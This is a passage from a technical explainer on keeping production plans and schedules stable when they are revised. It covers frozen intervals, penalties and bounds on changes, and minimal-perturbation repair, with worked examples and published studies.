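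In a more recent simulation, profit hardly changed as the frozen interval grew longer. Abay, Kaihara and Kokuryo (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Sales and Operations Planning with Plan Stability Objectives*, modeled pickup-truck production at Bishoftu Automotive Industry in Ethiopia, which buys its parts mainly from China. Parts took 6–10 months to arrive. The researchers varied the frozen interval from one to seven months and kept the following five months flexible, so the frozen share of the horizon rose from 17% to 58%. For each interval, they searched for the settings that gave the highest profit within limits on delays, lost sales and instability.

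Profit did not differ significantly between the intervals. Delayed orders fell by 63.4% as the interval grew beyond two months, but delivery times generally lengthened. Lost sales rose by 34.8% between one and two months, stayed level up to five months and were highest at seven. Part of this increase comes from an assumption that customers accept less additional delay when the frozen interval is longer.

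Abay and colleagues also report a 29.6% fall in "instability", by which they mean differences between consecutive months in the same plan. Their two measures of changes from one plan to the next moved much less. One fell by 2.6% as the interval grew beyond two months, and the other rose by 1.0% between one and three months. Freezing therefore made production smoother without making successive plans much more alike. They chose a three-month interval for their later experiments.

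The effect of freezing also depends on spare capacity. A factory with idle machines can catch up in the first period after the frozen interval, while a full factory may pass the delay on to later orders. Studies of limited capacity differ on how much freezing matters. In *Replanning the Master Production Schedule for a Capacity Constrained Job Shop*, Yang and Jacobs (1999) found that forecast errors, uneven demand, setup times, planned lead times and order sizes affected backlog and inventory more than the frozen interval or the frequency of re-planning. Xie, Zhao and Lee (2003) simulated several products sharing one limited resource under uncertain demand and found that the freezing settings significantly affected total cost. These findings are compatible, because freezing can have a significant effect even when other factors have larger ones.

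### How often to re-plan

Re-planning less often has similar advantages to freezing more of the plan. In Zhao and Lee's 1993 simulations, it reduced cost and instability and improved service, whether demand was known or uncertain. *Impact of forecast horizon on replanning frequencies* (1998), a preliminary study based on a paint company, found that re-planning every two months cost less than the other intervals it tested. The study assumed known demand and a three-month forecast window.

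Lin and colleagues show that this advice depends on the length of the frozen interval. Re-planning every two periods was relatively expensive when the interval was short compared with the cumulative lead time, but re-planning frequency usually had little effect on cost when the interval was long.

They then raised the cost of changes step by step for a product with a cumulative lead time of 17 periods. The best frozen interval grew steadily, but the best time between runs first increased and then decreased. Each run revises the R periods just beyond the part of the schedule that is still frozen, and then freezes them. With frequent runs and a long frozen interval, these periods are always far ahead, where changes are cheap. A firm with very costly changes may therefore do best to re-plan often while freezing a long stretch of the schedule.

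### Signs of a badly chosen frozen interval

If a factory regularly has to rush materials, its frozen interval may be too short. For the simpler product in Lin and colleagues' study, changing the schedule by one unit costs 10 at three periods ahead, 4.9 at seven and nothing from 12 onward, before they scale the costs up or down. If the factory freezes six periods, the earliest change falls in the seventh, where it still costs about half as much as in the third because the factory has already committed to some components. Freezing 12 periods avoids these costs but requires more safety stock.

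If the frozen interval is too long, people work around it. Sales staff promise urgent deliveries, supervisors change the sequence by hand, and the official schedule no longer matches the work. Jonsson and colleagues found late changes within a supposedly frozen interval at four automotive suppliers, although the data don't show who made them or why. Software can also cause such changes, so planners may want to check it before blaming their colleagues. A support note for SAP's *IBP* planning system describes runs that created, changed or deleted orders inside a frozen interval that users had set.

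Sometimes the supply of parts is too unreliable for any frozen interval to hold, and freezing the next three months of the plan would not make the parts arrive sooner. In practice, Bishoftu registered customers' orders, waited for parts to arrive before committing to delivery dates, and revised its production plan repeatedly.

A third sign is a burst of changes just beyond the frozen interval. Changes that the rules forbid this week collect in the first open period, and people hurry to submit requests before that period closes too. Planners can detect this by counting changes by the number of weeks left before the affected period begins. In Abay and colleagues' model, orders that exceed the sales limit at the fence move to the next month, or are lost if customers will not wait. No new order may enter the frozen months even when they have unused capacity, so the factory can turn customers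 away while machines stand idle.

Such bursts occur because the rules change abruptly at one date, which a gradually falling penalty for changes would avoid. In *A Control Theoretic Evaluation of Schedule Nervousness Suppression Techniques*, Braun and Schwartz (2012) compared a frozen interval with two methods that suppress changes throughout the schedule. They tested how much error in the forecast or production model each method could tolerate before repeated re-planning made the system unstable. Move suppression, one of the two alternatives, tolerated more error than the frozen interval, although they tested it only on a small problem.

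## Putting a price on changes

Planners can avoid the abrupt shift in rules at the end of a frozen interval by leaving the whole plan open and weighing each change against the money it saves.

### Three formulations

Let C(x) be the cost of plan x with the updated data, and D(x) its distance from the baseline plan under any of the measures described earlier. Planners can combine the two in three ways:

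- **Change penalty:** minimize C(x) + λ·D(x), where the weight λ is the charge for one unit of change.
- **Deviation bound:** minimize C(x) subject to D(x) ≤ ε.
- **Cost tolerance:** find the lowest possible cost, C*, then minimize D(x) subject to C(x) ≤ (1 + δ)·C*.

Suppose the cheapest plan costs 5,000 and differs from the baseline plan by 50 unrelated changes, each of which saves 9. Keeping the baseline plan would cost 5,450. The outcome depends heavily on the formulation:

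| Rule | Changes made | Cost | Accepted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 10 per change | 0 | 5,450 | 9.0% |
| Charge of 8 per change | 50 | 5,000 | 0% |
| At most 10 changes | 10 | 5,360 | 7.2% |
| Cost within 3% of the best | 34 | 5,144 | 2.9% |

If the baseline plan is still workable, a change penalty of λ guarantees that the new plan saves at least λ for each unit of change. But the penalty doesn't limit the number of changes or the total loss from rejecting changes that would save less than λ per unit. Rejecting 50 such changes can add up to a 9% loss.

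A deviation bound limits the number of changes but not the loss accepted to stay within it. It can also be impossible to satisfy, for example if a breakdown forces 12 changes and the bound is 10. If several plans within the bound have the same cost, the optimizer may return one with needless changes. A very small penalty on each change would prevent this.

A cost tolerance limits how much more a plan can cost than the cheapest one. It always has a solution, because the cheapest plan qualifies, but it doesn't limit the number of changes and it requires solving the problem twice. NXP already solves its wafer plan in a similar way. According to Weijers and colleagues, its software optimizes confirmed demand first, then forecast demand, safety stock and early production, and at each step chooses only among plans that are best for the earlier goals. Adding stability as a last step would amount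 to a tolerance of zero, so it would remove only the changes that come from choosing between equally good plans.

Some planners limit each period's quantity instead of the total change. In *Aggregate planning with Flexibility Requirements Profile*, Demirel, Özelkan and Lim (2018) use such limits to leave production more flexible than a frozen interval would. In an earlier simulation, *Flexible planning methods and procedures with Flexibility Requirements Profile* (Demirel, 2014) compared the two approaches over 24 periods. When demand varied little, average stock was 10 units with the limits and 254 with a frozen interval. When demand varied a lot, the averages were 494 and 1,410. These are single illustrative cases, but they suggest a factory can avoid a lot of unwanted stock by making small corrections early.

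### Compromises that a weight misses

A change penalty cannot find every good compromise, as a small example from Rener and colleagues shows. A machine is due to run three jobs, which take five hours, one hour and one hour, when a new four-hour job arrives. A schedule's score is the sum of each job's finishing time in hours multiplied by its importance, and lower is better. The five-hour job has an importance of 7, the one-hour jobs 1 each and the new job 12.

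Rener and colleagues look for the best schedule in which the old jobs shift by no more than seven hours in total. Its score is 145. Working through the other possible orders gives the full set of efficient schedules, meaning those that no other schedule beats on one criterion without being worse on the other:

| Schedule | Total shift (hours) | Score | Charge per hour that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
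| Old jobs as published, new job last | 0 | 180 | Above 5.5 |
| Long, short, new, short | 4 | 172 | None |
| New, one-hour pause, short, short, long | 7 | 145 | None |
| New, short, short, long | 8 | 136 | Between 1 and 5.5 |
| New, short, long, short | 10 | 134 | Exactly 1, in a tie |
| New, long, short, short | 12 | 132 | Below 1 |

The schedule with a seven-hour shift does not have the lowest total at any charge. At a charge of 5, its total is 180, compared with 176 for the eight-hour schedule. At a charge of 6, its total is 187, compared with 180 for leaving the old jobs alone. On a graph of score against total shift, the seven-hour schedule lies above the straight line joining the schedules on either side of it, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line. Limiting the total shift to seven hours does find this schedule, as does a cost tolerance of 10%.

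Using a weight can miss some useful plans because scheduling involves whole-number decisions. A machine cannot run a job seven-eighths first and one-eighth last, so some useful plans lie in the gaps between those the weight can select. If the factory could blend two schedules, it could reach every point on that line, and no better compromise would exist.

The seven-hour schedule gives up 9 points compared with the eight-hour schedule to save one hour of shift. That is poor value if every hour matters equally to the firm, but it is the right choice if seven hours is a real limit, perhaps because a truck leaves then.

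Even when a factory can divide its production freely, a weight on changes tends to produce all-or-nothing results. In the earlier example with two production lines, moving a unit to the cheaper line saves 0.01. The optimizer therefore moves all 100 units if the weight is just below 0.01 per unit and none if it is just above. With a bound of 30 moved units instead, it moves exactly 30.

The measure of change also affects how hard the problem is to solve. If the goal is to minimize the sum of all finishing times, a computer can solve the problem quickly, even with many jobs, when the limit is on the largest shift. With a limit on the total shift, the problem is NP-hard, and the solution time can grow very steeply with the number of jobs.

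### From setup charges to scheduling software

In *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (1979), Carlson, Jucker and Kropp added a charge to the objective for each setup that was not in the previous schedule. In the five-period example, moving the second run from period 3 to period 4 saves 10 but creates one new setup, so any charge above 10 per new setup keeps the old production periods.

A charge for new setups has no effect when the optimizer only removes an existing setup. Suppose the forecasts for periods 3 and 4 in the original four-period problem fall from 50 units to 25 each. Making everything in period 1 now costs 295, while keeping both runs costs 315. The optimizer therefore cancels the second run and raises the first order from 100 to 150 units, and the charge doesn't apply because no setup was added.

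*A Lot-Sizing Algorithm for Reducing Nervousness in MRP Systems* (Kropp and Carlson, 1984) extended the method to cancelled setups. In this case, a cancellation charge above 20 would keep the second run. Both kinds of change can be handled by modifying the setup costs in the Wagner–Whitin algorithm. If a setup normally costs S, adding one incurs an extra v, and cancelling one incurs u, the planner enters S + v for periods without a scheduled setup and S − u for periods with one. Every plan's total then differs from its true cost by the same constant, so the plans are ranked correctly and the original algorithm still works.

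Current scheduling software applies the same principle to people and appointments. Timefold's *Non-disruptive replanning* uses the example of a conference with a published program. The optimizer subtracts 1,000 points from the schedule's score for each talk that moves to another time slot, so it will move three talks only if the rest of the score improves by at least 3,000. It can still move a talk to satisfy a hard rule, such as not double-booking a speaker, however large the penalty.

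Timefold uses a finer scale for technicians who visit customers. Moving a visit to a different shift adds a penalty of 100 points, and moving it to a different vehicle adds another 100. Changing the start time adds one point per second. A delay of 3 minutes and 20 seconds therefore counts as much as sending a different technician, and a delay of an hour counts 18 times as much. That may suit a customer who is waiting at home, but not one who has asked for a technician they know. A single weight multiplies all three penalties, so raising it increases them all in the same proportion.

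### Setting the weight

The most defensible charge is the actual cost of a change. Suppose a hospital pays nurses 60 for a shift change at less than a week's notice, and the manager's time to arrange each change costs 15. The charge should then be 75 for changes within the coming week and 15 for later ones. Factories can similarly add up the overtime, rushed deliveries and scrapped material that a change causes.

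The planner has to check which of these costs are already in the objective. Demirel's model of a textile factory includes overtime, hiring and layoffs, so adding them to the change penalty would count them twice. The penalty should cover only what the objective leaves out, such as a supplier's extra work.

Where there are no invoices, planners can ask the people who use the schedule to choose between plans. Few people can name a fair price for a change, but most can make that choice. If a manager refuses eight changes that would save 300, the implied charge is at least 37.50 per change. If the same manager accepts eight changes to save 500, it is at most 62.50. A few such choices give a usable range. Weijers and colleagues describe an interactive method by Friese and Helber (2023) in which the planner chooses from a set of efficient plans at each stage. The method performed well, but large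 industrial problems are left to future research.

A limit on changes can be easier to discuss than a price, because managers often know roughly how many changes their staff can handle. Bishoftu, the Ethiopian truck maker, had no such limits, so Abay and colleagues tried different values in repeated simulations and asked company experts to check them. They settled on at most 4.5% delayed orders and 2.5% lost sales, along with limits on changes between plans.

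Planners can also trace the trade-off curve by solving the problem with a series of weights or bounds and plotting cost against change. They then look for the bend beyond which more stability becomes much more expensive. Bounds give a fuller curve because they also produce the plans that weights skip. Torabzadeh (2020) preferred weights in *Stochastic and fuzzy flexible aggregate production planning to manage plan stability*, partly because a known weight gives an answer in one run, while tracing the curve with bounds takes several. But a planner who doesn't yet know the right weight needs several runs either way.

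Many researchers rescale cost and change before weighting them, since one is in dollars and the other in units. Demirel first minimizes cost alone, which gives the lowest cost and the largest change, then holds production at the old quantities, which gives zero change and the highest cost. Demirel uses these extremes to rescale each criterion from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and minimizes w times the cost score plus (1 − w) times the change score.

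This looks tidy, but the charge now varies from one run to the next. Converted back into money, it is

λ = (1 − w)/w × (highest cost − lowest cost)/(largest change).

Suppose the cheapest plan changes 100 units and saves 1,000 compared with keeping the old quantities. Equal weights then charge 10 per unit changed. If the cheapest plan a week later changes 100 units but saves only 200, the same weights charge 2. The supplier's real cost per change is unlikely to have fallen by 80% in a week. Equal weights also make the cheapest plan and the unchanged plan tie every time, so a slight shift in the weights can swing the result from one extreme toward the other. A planner who wants the charge to reflect real costs should keep it in money.

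### What the trade-off curves look like

Demirel's simulations of the textile factory show a clear bend. They covered 16 demand patterns, with eight periods in each plan. Demirel reports the amount of change on a square-root scale, so the last column squares the averages to give a rough idea of the actual reduction:

| Weight on stability | Average cost | Extra cost | Change (square-root scale) | Approximate reduction in change |
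|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 644,290 | – | 11.1 | – |
| 0.3 | 644,180 | 0.0% | 10.9 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 647,737 | 0.5% | 9.7 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 676,508 | 5.0% | 5.3 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 708,814 | 10.0% | 1.2 | 99% |

The first quarter of the reduction added almost nothing to cost, and the differences in cost between the first three rows were not statistically significant. The rest raised cost by about 10%. With a weight of 0.9 on stability, production plans did not change at all. The results for weights of 0.5 and 0.7 are far apart, so a planner would want to test weights between them before choosing one.

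The extra cost in this table is relative to the first row, which is not the cheapest possible plan because all of these runs also limited how far each period's production could move. Average cost was 9% higher with the tight limits (1% steps) than with the loose ones (5% steps).

Torabzadeh extended the comparison to five industries, again with 16 demand patterns. The results below are from one version of the model, which replaces each uncertain demand with a typical value. The percentage is the average cost above that of the cheapest of the six methods compared. The second figure is instability, where 1.0 marks the most stable method.

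| Industry | Cost only | Cost and stability weighted | Limits on each quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 0.3%; 4.2 | 0.6%; 2.4 | 6.5%; 2.0 |
| Car parts | 0.9%; 10.2 | 0.4%; 1.0 | 0.1%; 7.1 |
| Machinery | 0.1%; 11.4 | 1.4%; 3.4 | 4.0%; 4.1 |
| Wood and paper | 0.0%; 3.4 | 0.4%; 2.4 | 9.4%; 2.1 |
| Air conditioning | 0.0%; 2.3 | 2.0%; 1.8 | 14.6%; 1.6 |

Adding a weight on stability reduced instability by 22% to 90% and raised the cost gap by at most two percentage points. For car parts, the weighted plans were slightly cheaper, perhaps because they reacted less to forecasts that soon changed again.

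For the same factories and demand, stability was much more expensive when Torabzadeh modeled the uncertainty in demand differently, by maximizing how fully the plan satisfies its least satisfied requirement. The weighted plans were then the most stable, or nearly so, in every industry, but they cost 23.7% more than the cheapest method in wood and paper and 13.4% more in air conditioning.

The limits on each quantity did badly on cost in four of the five industries, but that doesn't mean deviation bounds are worse than weights in general. A separate limit on every period prevents one large, valuable change even if the rest of the plan stays the same, while a bound on the total change would allow it.

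*Bi-objective aggregate production planning for managing plan stability* (Özelkan, Torabzadeh, Demirel and colleagues, 2023) continued this work. Weijers and colleagues summarize its result as less nervousness than traditional planning at a comparable production cost.

Koca, Yaman and Aktürk (2018), in *Stochastic lot sizing problem with nervousness considerations*, combined bounds with a penalty. They allowed no changes to the setups, promised an amount of production for each period, and let actual production differ from that amount only within a range and at a cost. The factory could also pay to run its machines faster. They report that nervousness costs fell significantly for a relatively small increase in total cost.

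On a single machine, a revised schedule can stay close to the original without finishing later. In *One machine rescheduling heuristics with efficiency and stability as criteria* (1993), Wu, Storer and Chang rescheduled a machine after a disruption, balancing makespan (the time at which the last job finishes) against changes in either the start times or the order of the jobs. They found that stability could increase significantly "with little or no sacrifice in makespan". This is plausible because many different orders of the same jobs keep a machine busy for the same length of time, so the planner has many equally short schedules to choose from. Fewer schedules tie on a score that depends on when each customer's job finishes, like the one in Rener and colleagues' example, where keeping the old jobs exactly as published raises the score by 36%.

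A firm may also improve cost and stability together by changing something outside the schedule. In Abay and colleagues' simulation, Bishoftu could buy parts from two suppliers instead of one. Profit rose by 0.7% and changes between successive plans fell by 0.2–0.4%, even though the second supplier charged 1.5% more per unit. Early deliveries from one supplier covered for late deliveries from the other. The gains are small, and delayed orders rose by 14.5%, but Bishoftu could not have achieved these gains with one supplier by adjusting a weight or bound.

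### When the price protects the wrong plan

If the weight is too high, the optimizer keeps the old plan after it has stopped making sense. In Timefold's example for technicians, Beth is the preferred technician for a 90-minute visit, but she is working only one hour that day, so the optimizer sends Ann. Beth then becomes available for most of the day. With the weight set to 100, moving the visit to Beth's new shift would subtract at least 20,000 points from the score. The original plan is only 3,964 points short of a perfect score, so no improvement in travel or preferences could offset the penalty. The visit is effectively pinned, and the optimizer would move it only to fix a broken rule or assign an unassigned visit.

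Timefold presents this as the intended outcome, and it is sensible if Ann is already on the way or the customer has been told to expect Ann. But the same penalty would apply even if nobody had seen the plan yet. Planners can avoid setting the weight too high by comparing it with the largest saving a change could plausibly bring.

The example also shows what happens when the baseline plan is poor. Ann got the visit only because Beth was unavailable, but the penalty protects the assignment regardless of the reason for it. If a published roster accidentally gives one nurse four weekends in a row, every correction incurs a penalty, and the optimizer may leave the mistake in place. Planners can waive the penalty for assignments they know to be wrong. They can also run the optimizer occasionally with no penalty, to check whether the plan they are protecting has become much worse than one made without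 it.

Small changes can also accumulate. Timefold measures disruption against the plan in force when each run starts, so each revision becomes the baseline for the next. With a limit of 10 minutes per run, six runs can move an appointment by an hour without breaking the limit. This baseline also means that a penalty on changes can discourage restoring the original time. If a visit moves from 9:00 to 10:00 and the reason for the move disappears, returning it to the time first promised to the customer incurs the same penalty as the first move.

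One remedy is to measure changes from the last plan that people received, instead of the last plan the software produced. Another is to count every revision. For each period, Abay and colleagues add up all the changes to an order over successive plans and divide the total by the order's current size. An order that goes from 100 to 150 and back scores 1.0 on this measure. They limit the average score to 0.98, so earlier revisions leave less room for later ones.

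## Repairing a broken plan with the fewest changes

As long as the baseline plan still works, any change to it is optional. A breakdown or a sick call often makes the plan unworkable, and planners may then want to find the smallest set of changes that repairs it.

### The minimal perturbation problem

The minimal perturbation problem is to find a feasible plan for the changed situation with the fewest or smallest changes. If F′ is the set of plans that satisfy all constraints after the disruption, and D(x) is the distance of plan x from the baseline plan, the problem is to

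minimize D(x) subject to x being in F′.

According to Phillips, Walker and colleagues' *Integer Programming for Minimal Perturbation Problems in University Course Timetabling*, El Sakkout, Richards and Wallace gave the first comprehensive treatment of the minimal perturbation problem in 1998, and El Sakkout and Wallace proposed an algorithm in 2000. Their D was the total shift in the start and end times of activities already in the schedule, but any of the measures described earlier can replace it.

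The cost of the plan does not appear in this definition. A small staffing example shows why that matters. Three workers each cover one of three shifts, at these costs:

| Worker | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The cheapest plan puts A on shift 1, B on shift 2 and C on shift 3 (A1, B2, C3 for short) and costs 9. Then A becomes unable to work shift 1. Four plans remain:

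| Plan | People moved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A3, B1, C2 | 3 | 12 |
| A2, B1, C3 | 2 | 13 |
| A3, B2, C1 | 2 | 14 |
| A2, B3, C1 | 3 | 16 |

Re-optimization picks the first plan and moves all three people, although only A has a problem. At least two people have to move, because A must take somebody else's shift. Two plans achieve this minimum, so the planner uses cost as a tie-breaker. The best repair then costs 13, which is 1 (8.3%) more than the cheapest workable plan, at 12.

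Planners can solve larger problems of this kind by adding a high penalty, say 100, to every assignment that differs from the baseline plan, and then minimizing the total as usual. In the example, the best repair makes two changes and costs 13, for a total of 213. No plan costs more than 17, so the optimizer never makes an extra change to save money. The software that solved the original problem can therefore find the repair just as easily.

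In many scheduling problems, finding any workable plan is already difficult. Several methods use the old plan to narrow the search.

### Constraint search guided by the old plan

A constraint search gives each decision a value, rules out values that would break a constraint, and backtracks when a decision has no values left. To repair a plan, the search can try each decision's old value first. Phillips and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Zivan, Grubshtein and Meisels that organizes the search by which decisions change. The search can drop any set of changes that is already as large as the best repair found so far.

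The number of possible sets grows quickly, however. A roster with 100 assignments has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. El Sakkout and Wallace reduced the work by combining constraint search with linear programming:

1. A linear program finds the start times closest to the published ones. It respects the timing rules but ignores limits on machines and people.
2. If the resulting schedule doesn't overbook anything, it is a workable repair.
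3. Otherwise, the search picks two activities that compete for the same resource, adds a rule that one must finish before the other starts, and solves the linear program again.
4. The search also tries the opposite rule, unless the total shift is already at least as large as in the best repair found.

Suppose a machine is due to run job X for three hours from hour 0, job Y for two hours from hour 3 and job Z for one hour from hour 5. Job X turns out to need five hours, and no job can start before its published time. The search goes as follows:

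| Added rules | Start of X, Y, Z | Total shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3, 5 | 0 | X and Y overlap |
| X before Y | 0, 5, 5 | 2 | Y and Z overlap |
| X before Y, Y before Z | 0, 5, 7 | 4 | Workable |
| X before Y, Z before Y | 0, 6, 5 | 3 | Workable |
| Y before X | 5, 3, 5 | 5 | Dropped |

The best repair runs Z at its published time and delays Y by three hours. The search can drop the last row even though X and Z still overlap, because adding rules can only increase the shift. If it has time to finish, this method proves that no smaller repair exists, unlike a rule of thumb.

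### Fixing one conflict at a time

Iterative repair is faster but does not provide that proof. *Rescheduling with Iterative Repair*, by Zweben, Davis and colleagues, describes GERRY, a NASA system for scheduling the inspection and repair of space shuttles between flights. Managers at the Kennedy Space Center often had to change this schedule because staff were unavailable, work ran late or inspectors found new faults.

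GERRY starts with a complete schedule that contains conflicts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a conflict, such as several simultaneous tasks that need more of a resource than there is.
2. For each task involved, consider moving it to the next earlier or next later time when the resource is free.
3. Score the moves. A move scores well if the task uses about as much of the resource as the overload, if few other tasks depend on its timing, and if the new time is close to the old one.
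4. Choose a move at random, favoring high scores, and shift any dependent tasks to keep the required sequence.
5. Keep the new schedule if its total penalty is lower. If it is higher, usually undo the move, but sometimes keep it so that the search doesn't get stuck. Such exceptions become rarer as the search goes on.

The total penalty includes a penalty for each conflict and another for each task moved from its original time. To test the second penalty, Zweben and colleagues took a conflict-free schedule for the shuttle mission STS-43 and created five problems from it, each by moving ten tasks at random. They varied the penalty per changed task from 0 to 50 while keeping the penalty per overbooked resource at 10, and ran GERRY 20 times on each problem at each setting, for up to ten minutes per run.

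Raising the penalty for changes to about 20 greatly reduced the number of changed tasks and added only a few conflicts. Above 20, conflicts rose quickly and the number of changes fell more slowly. Search times generally increased with the penalty.

GERRY scores changes and conflicts on the same scale, which causes trouble when the penalty for changes is high. At a penalty of 50, moving one task counts as much as leaving five resources overbooked, so a schedule that nobody can carry out can score better than a workable one. Timefold's software avoids this by ranking hard rules above any penalty. Moving the ten tasks back would have repaired each of GERRY's test schedules, but a random search is not guaranteed to find such a small repair.

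### Growing the neighborhood until a repair exists

Phillips and colleagues combined small, local repairs with an exact method for course timetables at the University of Auckland, where each lecture or tutorial needs a time and a room. A timetable can break when too many students enroll for the room, when a room closes, or when faculties choose times with too few suitable rooms.

In 2013, the timetable had about 5,000 events, 250 rooms and 50 weekly time periods. A model with a yes-or-no decision for every combination could have millions of decisions. Phillips and colleagues instead remove each event that no longer fits and search for a new place near its old one:

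1. Choose a time period with unplaced events.
2. Define a small neighborhood around it, with a few nearby time periods, some rooms of similar size and equipment, and the events now in those rooms. Fix everything else.
3. Use integer programming, which handles yes-or-no decisions exactly, to find how many events in the neighborhood can have a place.
4. If that number is no higher than before, enlarge the neighborhood and return to step 3.
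5. If it is higher, solve again to place that many events with the least disruption.
6. Repeat until every event has a place.

The exact solver matters in step 4 because it can prove that no repair exists in the current neighborhood, so the neighborhood grows only when necessary. A person or a rule of thumb that fails to find a repair can't tell whether one exists there. Disruption counts as 1 for each hour an event moves within the day and 2 for each day it moves, plus a very small amount for a new room.

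The method placed every event in all of the tests. Here are three of them:

| Situation | Unplaced events | Events that changed time | Solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the timetable, semester 1, 2010 | 26 | 33 | 0.9 seconds |
| Building the timetable, semester 2, 2013 | 110 | 140 | 33.2 seconds |
| Closing two rooms, semester 2, 2013 | 52 | 38 | 5.9 seconds |

Most of the events that changed time moved by only one hour. Fewer events had to change time than the room closure had left unplaced, because some could use another room at the same hour. The university can also run such a test before deciding whether to turn a teaching room into offices.

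Repairs often involve a chain of moves. In another test, two introductory courses had more students than expected, which left five lectures without a large enough room. The Wednesday law lecture moved from 12:00 to 11:00 and took another lecture's room. That lecture moved to a free room that was unsuitable for the law class. On Friday, the law lecture kept its time and a statistics lecture moved an hour earlier to make room. The statistics students had to change their plans even though their own course had no problem. The full repair involved six one-hour moves.

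Moving more events is sometimes less disruptive. Many courses at Auckland hold all their lectures at the same time of day, so Phillips and colleagues tested a second measure of disruption that adds 5 points for each extra hour of the day a course uses. Moving one of three weekly lectures by two hours then scores 7 points, while moving all three scores 6. With this measure, the repair for the two oversubscribed courses moved seven events by an hour and one by a day, but every course that had a regular hour kept one.

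These repairs may not be the smallest possible for the whole timetable, because the method fixes one trouble spot at a time and stops at the first neighborhood that helps. A larger search might find a better combination. The method always measures disruption against the original timetable, so a later step can remove a penalty by returning an event to its old time. Phillips and colleagues also suggest adding a measure of fairness, so that no single course or faculty bears too many of the changes.

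Auckland's timetable was relatively easy to repair because it was close to workable and had spare rooms. Universities typically use their rooms in only about half of the available periods. The approach has also worked for train crews. Rezanova and Ryan (2010) used a growing neighborhood to limit disruption to drivers' duties. Purdue University in the United States uses a different method for course timetables, a local search that Müller, Rudová and Barták developed.

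### Rejoining the old schedule

A repair can also be limited in time. Bean, Birge and colleagues (1991) proposed match-up scheduling, in which a factory departs from its schedule after a disruption and returns to it at a chosen later point, leaving the rest of the published schedule unchanged.

Suppose a machine has this schedule and breaks down from hour 3 to hour 5:

| Job | Published time | Time after the breakdown | Delay |
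|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6–8 | 7–9 | 1 |
| 4 | 9–12 | 9–12 | 0 |

The published schedule has an idle hour before job 3 and another before job 4. These absorb the two lost hours, so the machine rejoins its schedule at hour 9. To find a point where the machine can rejoin, the planner first tries an early one and reschedules only the work before it. If no acceptable schedule finishes that work in time, the planner tries a later point.

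People whose work begins after the rejoining point don't need to hear about the disruption. But the method relies on idle time or some other way to catch up, such as moving work to another machine. If the four jobs had followed one another without a break, every later job would have been two hours late until the first gap. Planners have to decide how much idle time to include when they make the original schedule.

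### A menu of repairs

A dispatcher does not always want the smallest repair. Among the three workers, moving a third person saves 1, and a manager might reasonably choose either plan. *Learning to recover* (Abdellaoui, Benabbou and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that offers this choice for log trucks in Canada.

A weekly plan tells each truck when to travel between its base, the forest sites and the mills. Nearly every week, a disruption such as a closed road or a broken truck makes part of the plan unworkable. Dispatchers at the researchers' partner company did not want the software to impose a single new plan. They preferred a very stable plan after a minor disruption but would accept larger changes if the savings were substantial.

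The method first finds k_min, the smallest number of yes-or-no decisions that must change to make the plan feasible. Each decision records whether a particular truck makes a particular movement at a particular time, so changing one trip changes several decisions. Everything that happened before the disruption stays fixed. If the old plan still works, as it may after a change in demand, k_min is zero.

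Finding k_min takes seconds because this step ignores routing costs. The software then searches for the lowest-cost plan with at most k changes, repeating the search for a series of larger values of k. Each run can take up to three minutes. Raising the limit never increases the lowest possible cost, since every plan that met the old limit still qualifies. The cost therefore falls in steps as k rises, and the menu contains one plan for each step the software finds. For the three workers, the complete menu would be a plan with two moves at a cost of 13 and a plan with three moves at a cost of 12.

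Because there isn't time to try every limit, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which to try next:

- A fixed grid tries ten evenly spaced limits in order.
- Interval splitting looks between two limits where the cost drops most, and takes a small step outward when no such interval remains.
- A learned rule uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to choose between a small step, a large step, splitting an interval and stopping.

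They tested the rules on 20 weekly instances from the company's operations in late 2024 and early 2025. Each week had 10 simulated disruptions, for a total of 200, and each rule had 15 minutes per disruption. These are the averages:

| Search rule | Solver runs that added a plan to the menu | Routing cost of the cheapest plan, compared with before the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 32.7% | +6.34% |
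| Interval splitting | 48.2% | +7.05% |
| Learned rule | 70.6% | +3.35% |

The 3.35% is the difference in cost between a plan for a disrupted week and a plan for the same week without the disruption. It includes detours and other costs that no plan could avoid, and it is based on the cheapest plan on each menu, which has the most changes. It therefore doesn't measure the loss accepted for stability. To calculate that loss, a planner would have to compare a more stable plan with the cheapest possible plan for the same disrupted week.

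The differences between the three figures show how well each rule used its 15 minutes. Interval splitting spent much of that time near the most stable plan and often failed to reach cheaper plans further from it. Routing cost also leaves out the penalty for wood that the mills don't receive, so a plan can look cheaper because it delivers less.

The learned rule requires about 25 hours of training for each weekly plan, which the company can do over the weekend. The test also assumed that dispatchers know the location of every truck and how long each disruption will last, but many forestry companies still rely on radio calls and manual reports. The researchers chose the frequency and length of the simulated disruptions after discussions with the company and did not estimate them from incident records.

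### When finding the best repair is hard

*A Theory and Algorithms for Combinatorial Reoptimization*, by Schieber, Shachnai and colleagues, shows that having a good old plan can make the new problem harder when changes carry a transition cost. An optimizer that uses the old plan only as a starting point is free to move away from it, but a transition cost on every departure makes the old plan an additional restriction. The work extends a 2012 conference paper by Shachnai, Tamir and Tamir.

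Schieber and colleagues rate an algorithm by two numbers, r and ρ. Its transition cost is at most r times the minimum needed to reach an optimal plan, and its plan's score is within a factor of ρ of the best. In the three-worker example, reaching the optimal plan takes three moves, so the two-move repair has r = 2/3, and its ρ is 13/12.

For some problems, an algorithm can achieve r = 1 and ρ = 1 with little more work than the original problem required. One example is choosing the cheapest set of links to connect a network, provided the software can already solve that problem efficiently. For other problems, algorithms can bring both numbers as close to 1 as the planner wants, but getting closer takes more time.

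Baram and Tamir, in *Reoptimization of the Minimum Total Flow-Time Scheduling Problem*, give an example with six jobs that take 1 to 6 hours. All six are due to run on one machine, shortest first, when a second machine becomes available. The goal is to minimize the sum of the finishing times. Working through the possible moves gives these results:

| Jobs moved to the new machine | Lowest sum of finishing times |
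|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 34 |

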